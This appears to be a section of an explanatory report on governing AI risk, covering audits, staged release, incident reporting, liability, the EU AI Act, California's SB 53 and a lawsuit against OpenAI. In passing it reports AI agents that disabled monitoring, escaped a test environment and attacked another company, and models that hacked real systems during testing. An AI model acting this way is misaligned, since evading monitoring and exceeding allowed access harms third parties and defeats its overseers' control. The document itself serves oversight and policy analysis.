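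Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Today's audits can therefore make deception harder without ruling it out.

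An accurate audit can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring, along with a new review after any major change or serious incident.

Companies may soon hire many more auditors. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed that frontier AI developers would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The underlying accord is not binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to set up independent committees by the end of January to review their compliance with the accord.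 Officials and companies had still not fully defined the "critical areas" that the companies' new internal controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Can outsiders do any better?

Outside assessors may lack access, skill or independence, or share the company's blind spots. The evidence on independence is unusually good, though it comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some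 of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

This suggests that how companies choose and pay auditors matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards for AI, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. But specialists still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers of AI, whereas anyone with the right instrument can check a pollution reading. If the tests are poor, even independent auditors who report their results honestly can miss the dangers they were hired to assess.

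An outside auditor can be useful even if it misses more dangers than a company's own staff. Suppose the staff miss 30% of serious dangers and the auditor, who knows the model less well, misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 15%, but if the auditor overlooks everything the staff overlook, the figure will stay at 30%. An auditing firm made up entirely of former AI developers could easily be closer to the second case. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and colleagues suggest that firms without enough expertise of their own form consortia, which would help most if some of the members came from other fields.

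### Panels of people who could be affected

Companies could also consult the people their models might harm. Medicine offers a precedent. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists objected to drug trials that barred participants from taking other medicines. Researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the drug they were testing, but people with a fatal disease had strong reasons to break the rule in secret, which made the results less reliable. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned the trials.

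A panel for a companion chatbot could include teenagers, parents and people who have become dependent on such a chatbot. They would be much more likely than a security expert to ask what happens when the company changes the chatbot's personality overnight. The company can find such people before release, because it usually knows who its customers will be.

Panels mainly help with dangers that developers don't see. They are much less useful for technical dangers, such as a flaw in cryptography, and they can't reveal what a company withholds from them. A company could also choose agreeable members or ignore their advice. Panels would work better if someone else chose the members and the company had to respond publicly to their concerns.

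### Staged release with monitoring

A company can also release a model in stages and watch what happens. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. When it released the largest, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

This helps with dangers that nobody predicted, provided they are common enough to appear in a small trial. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week. A week's trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including a case (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 30,000 users, the chance is about 95%. If the company instead released it to 500 million people, the chatbot would seriously harm about 50,000 of them in the first week.

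The company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small number of users, but they liked it. A trial may miss harms that take years to develop or that fall on people who don't use the product, such as the women in DeepNude's pictures. Staged release can't prevent harm that occurs while the company is still testing the model, as happened at Hugging Face. Staged release also works much better for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

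### Incident reporting

Reporting rules are aimed at companies that notice a problem and don't disclose it, but they can also alert other companies to problems they hadn't noticed. Anthropic and Meta both had models that hacked real systems during testing, so an early report from one developer might have led others to check their own tests.

A reporting rule can't help if its definition of an incident is too narrow. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident without injuries could still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer has to judge first whether it did, much as biologists have to recognise their own dangerous projects.

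People also report less when they expect punishment. Since 1976, American aviation has partly addressed this by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. A similar system for AI could cover near misses while leaving companies responsible for harm they cause.

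### Liability

Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for damage, changes a company's incentives directly. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would face an expected cost of $100 million, so it would accept the $50 million delay. Nobody in government would need to know which precaution was best, because the company would have a reason to find it.

But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Victims may also be unable to show which model harmed them, because some products, such as undressing apps, do not disclose the models they use. Even successful claims can take years.

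Liability can also discourage foresight, because a company that writes down a danger creates evidence that it knew about it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cites two of OpenAI's own publications against it, including the October report about agents that disabled monitoring. The more courts punish companies for what they have written, the more lawyers will advise them to write less. Courts can reduce this problem by treating companies that fail to look for dangers at least as severely as those that record a danger and fail to deal with it.

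### What the law treats as foreseeable

Legal foreseeability usually depends on what a reasonable person or company would have expected, not on what the defendant expected. A company therefore can't escape responsibility just by failing to look for risks. American courts also generally ask whether the broad kind of harm was foreseeable, without requiring anyone to have predicted exactly how it would happen.

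The EU's AI Act applies this idea before any harm occurs. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition also covers misuse by people who mean no harm, such as a manager who uses hiring scores to choose whom to dismiss, believing this to be fair.

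These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so it would probably not have required the pix2pix researchers to consider an undressing app.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign it must write scenarios showing how each serious risk they have identified could lead to harm. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code when it appeared in 2025, and Meta refused.

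SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of such risks. They must disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which helps when a company won't disclose what its staff have seen.

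### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state relies on two older, more general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claims that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and knew that the models it was testing were dangerous. The state says that OpenAI removed protections it uses in public products, put the models in a flawed test environment, and ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

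The warnings over ten years are weak evidence by themselves, because they were about a broad kind of harm and not about when it would happen. The signs of escape are much stronger evidence, because they concerned OpenAI's own agents and came before the attack. Hindsight bias can't have created signs that were already there, although it could make them look clearer than they were.

OpenAI might reply that most losses of control cause no harm. If only one in 80 led to an attack on another company, a single loss of control would be a poor predictor of an attack. But a company that lost control 80 times would have a 63% chance of at least one attack (1 − (79/80)⁸⁰). Harm that is unlikely in any one test can therefore be foreseeable across a programme of testing.

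OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It points out that it has published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent one and strengthened its safeguards. A problem shared by other developers would support the state's claim that the danger was foreseeable, but it would make it harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless.

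The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it operates, which would probably matter more. The allegations were still unproven in early December 2026.

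### Bills in Congress

Three bills in the US Congress would reduce the government's reliance on developers' own assessments. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference | Status |
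|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards before internal or external use | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Introduced by Representative Lori Trahan, without the Republican who co-led the original |

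The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have better access than most outsiders and would test models before companies used them internally, which could catch dangers that a check before public release would find too late. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The MONITOR Act deals most directly with commercial interest, because a company could no longer make the final decision on releasing its own model. But government evaluators and independent organisations would both have to recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies they would be judging.

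None of the three bills would override stronger state laws such as SB 53, but earlier proposals would have. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set uniform national standards to keep rules from varying by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws.

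Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but until the evaluators were in place, would depend mainly on voluntary testing and the companies' own reports to learn that a model was dangerous.
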